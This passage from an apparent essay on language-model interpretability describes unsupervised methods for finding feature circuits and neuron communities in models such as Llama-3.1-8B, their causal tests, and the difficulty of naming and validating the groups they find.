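In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches. They clustered the predictions of a 70-million-parameter model using its activations, its gradients or both, then traced a circuit of features for each of thousands of clusters. Two of the clusters they examined each looked like a single mechanism but turned out to involve several. In one, where the model predicts "to", one feature promotes the word after words that can take an infinitive, and another promotes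 it after the object of a verb or preposition. In the other, where the model continues sequences, some features handle succession in general, while others detect a particular earlier pattern and copy from it. Groups found without human labels can therefore merge different mechanisms, as can groups based on human labels.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest attempt so far. The researchers looked for groups of *neurons*, the single units of a feed-forward network, that Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly uses together. For each of about ten million prompts, they estimated which five neurons in each layer most affected the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used an algorithm to divide this network of links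 into *communities*.

This grouping came with causal tests on another ten million prompts, unlike a grouping by distance. A community passed the test on a prompt if removing the community substantially changed the model's prediction, and if keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers largely preserved the prediction. In one community, six neurons in six layers promote words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Those layers contain 86,016 neurons, but keeping these six and four others that are active almost everywhere was enough to preserve most predictions.

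Some communities do not match the tasks that people name. One supports multiplication in plain arithmetic, in prime factorisation and in converting kilometres to miles, which a person might well list as three tasks. Another promotes "each" only when it begins the phrase "each other".

The result is still far from a full list of the model's own tasks. On 10.3% of the prompts, some community passed the tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The figure fell to 3.3% when a single community had to account for at least twelve layers. The communities also depended on the choice of text and on how finely the algorithm divided the network. At each setting, a neuron could belong to only one community, even if the model uses it for several purposes. The largest class of communities completes common phrases because most of the prompts were ordinary web pages, encyclopedia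 articles and mathematical text, so a researcher interested in instructions would have to run the method on instructions.

These methods also give up the main advantage of the contrastive design, because groups drawn from ordinary text don't share queries. To keep that control, one could combine every adjective with every instruction and cluster only those prompts. Another option is to adapt the algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. This favours labels that reflect a single concept for the model. A similar search over a set of instructions might find the division that the model predicts most easily, without anyone having to say in advance what the division is about.

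### Groups without a name

Such a search might group half the antonym prompts with some of the synonym prompts for no reason anyone can see. A researcher could still test the group causally, because Shilov and colleagues compare each altered prediction with the model's own normal prediction and need no answer key. But much of the contrastive method would stop working. Without knowing what the task is, a person can't list the acceptable answers, and so can't tell whether the model does it well. They also can't write a paraphrase set, because rewording an instruction requires knowing which part of its meaning to keep.

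A group without a descriptive name is also hard to use outside the study that found it. Marks and colleagues call their cluster about "to" "Cluster 475", a label that means nothing in another model. A second team could match the clusters by comparing the prompts in them, but it couldn't predict whether a new prompt belongs without running the model.

A name added afterwards helps only if it fits. Shilov and colleagues had another language model sort their communities into eight classes written by people, which brings human categories back in at the last step. They warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

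Their work on "an" shows how to check a name properly. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the whole community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an". But the community could have handled only a few common phrases, so they also drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without regard to the community. Removing the six neurons changed the prediction on most of them. The name passed both checks, but the second was possible only because a computer can pick out prompts that end in "an". For a group that mixed some antonyms with some synonyms, somebody would first have to guess the rule that defines the group.
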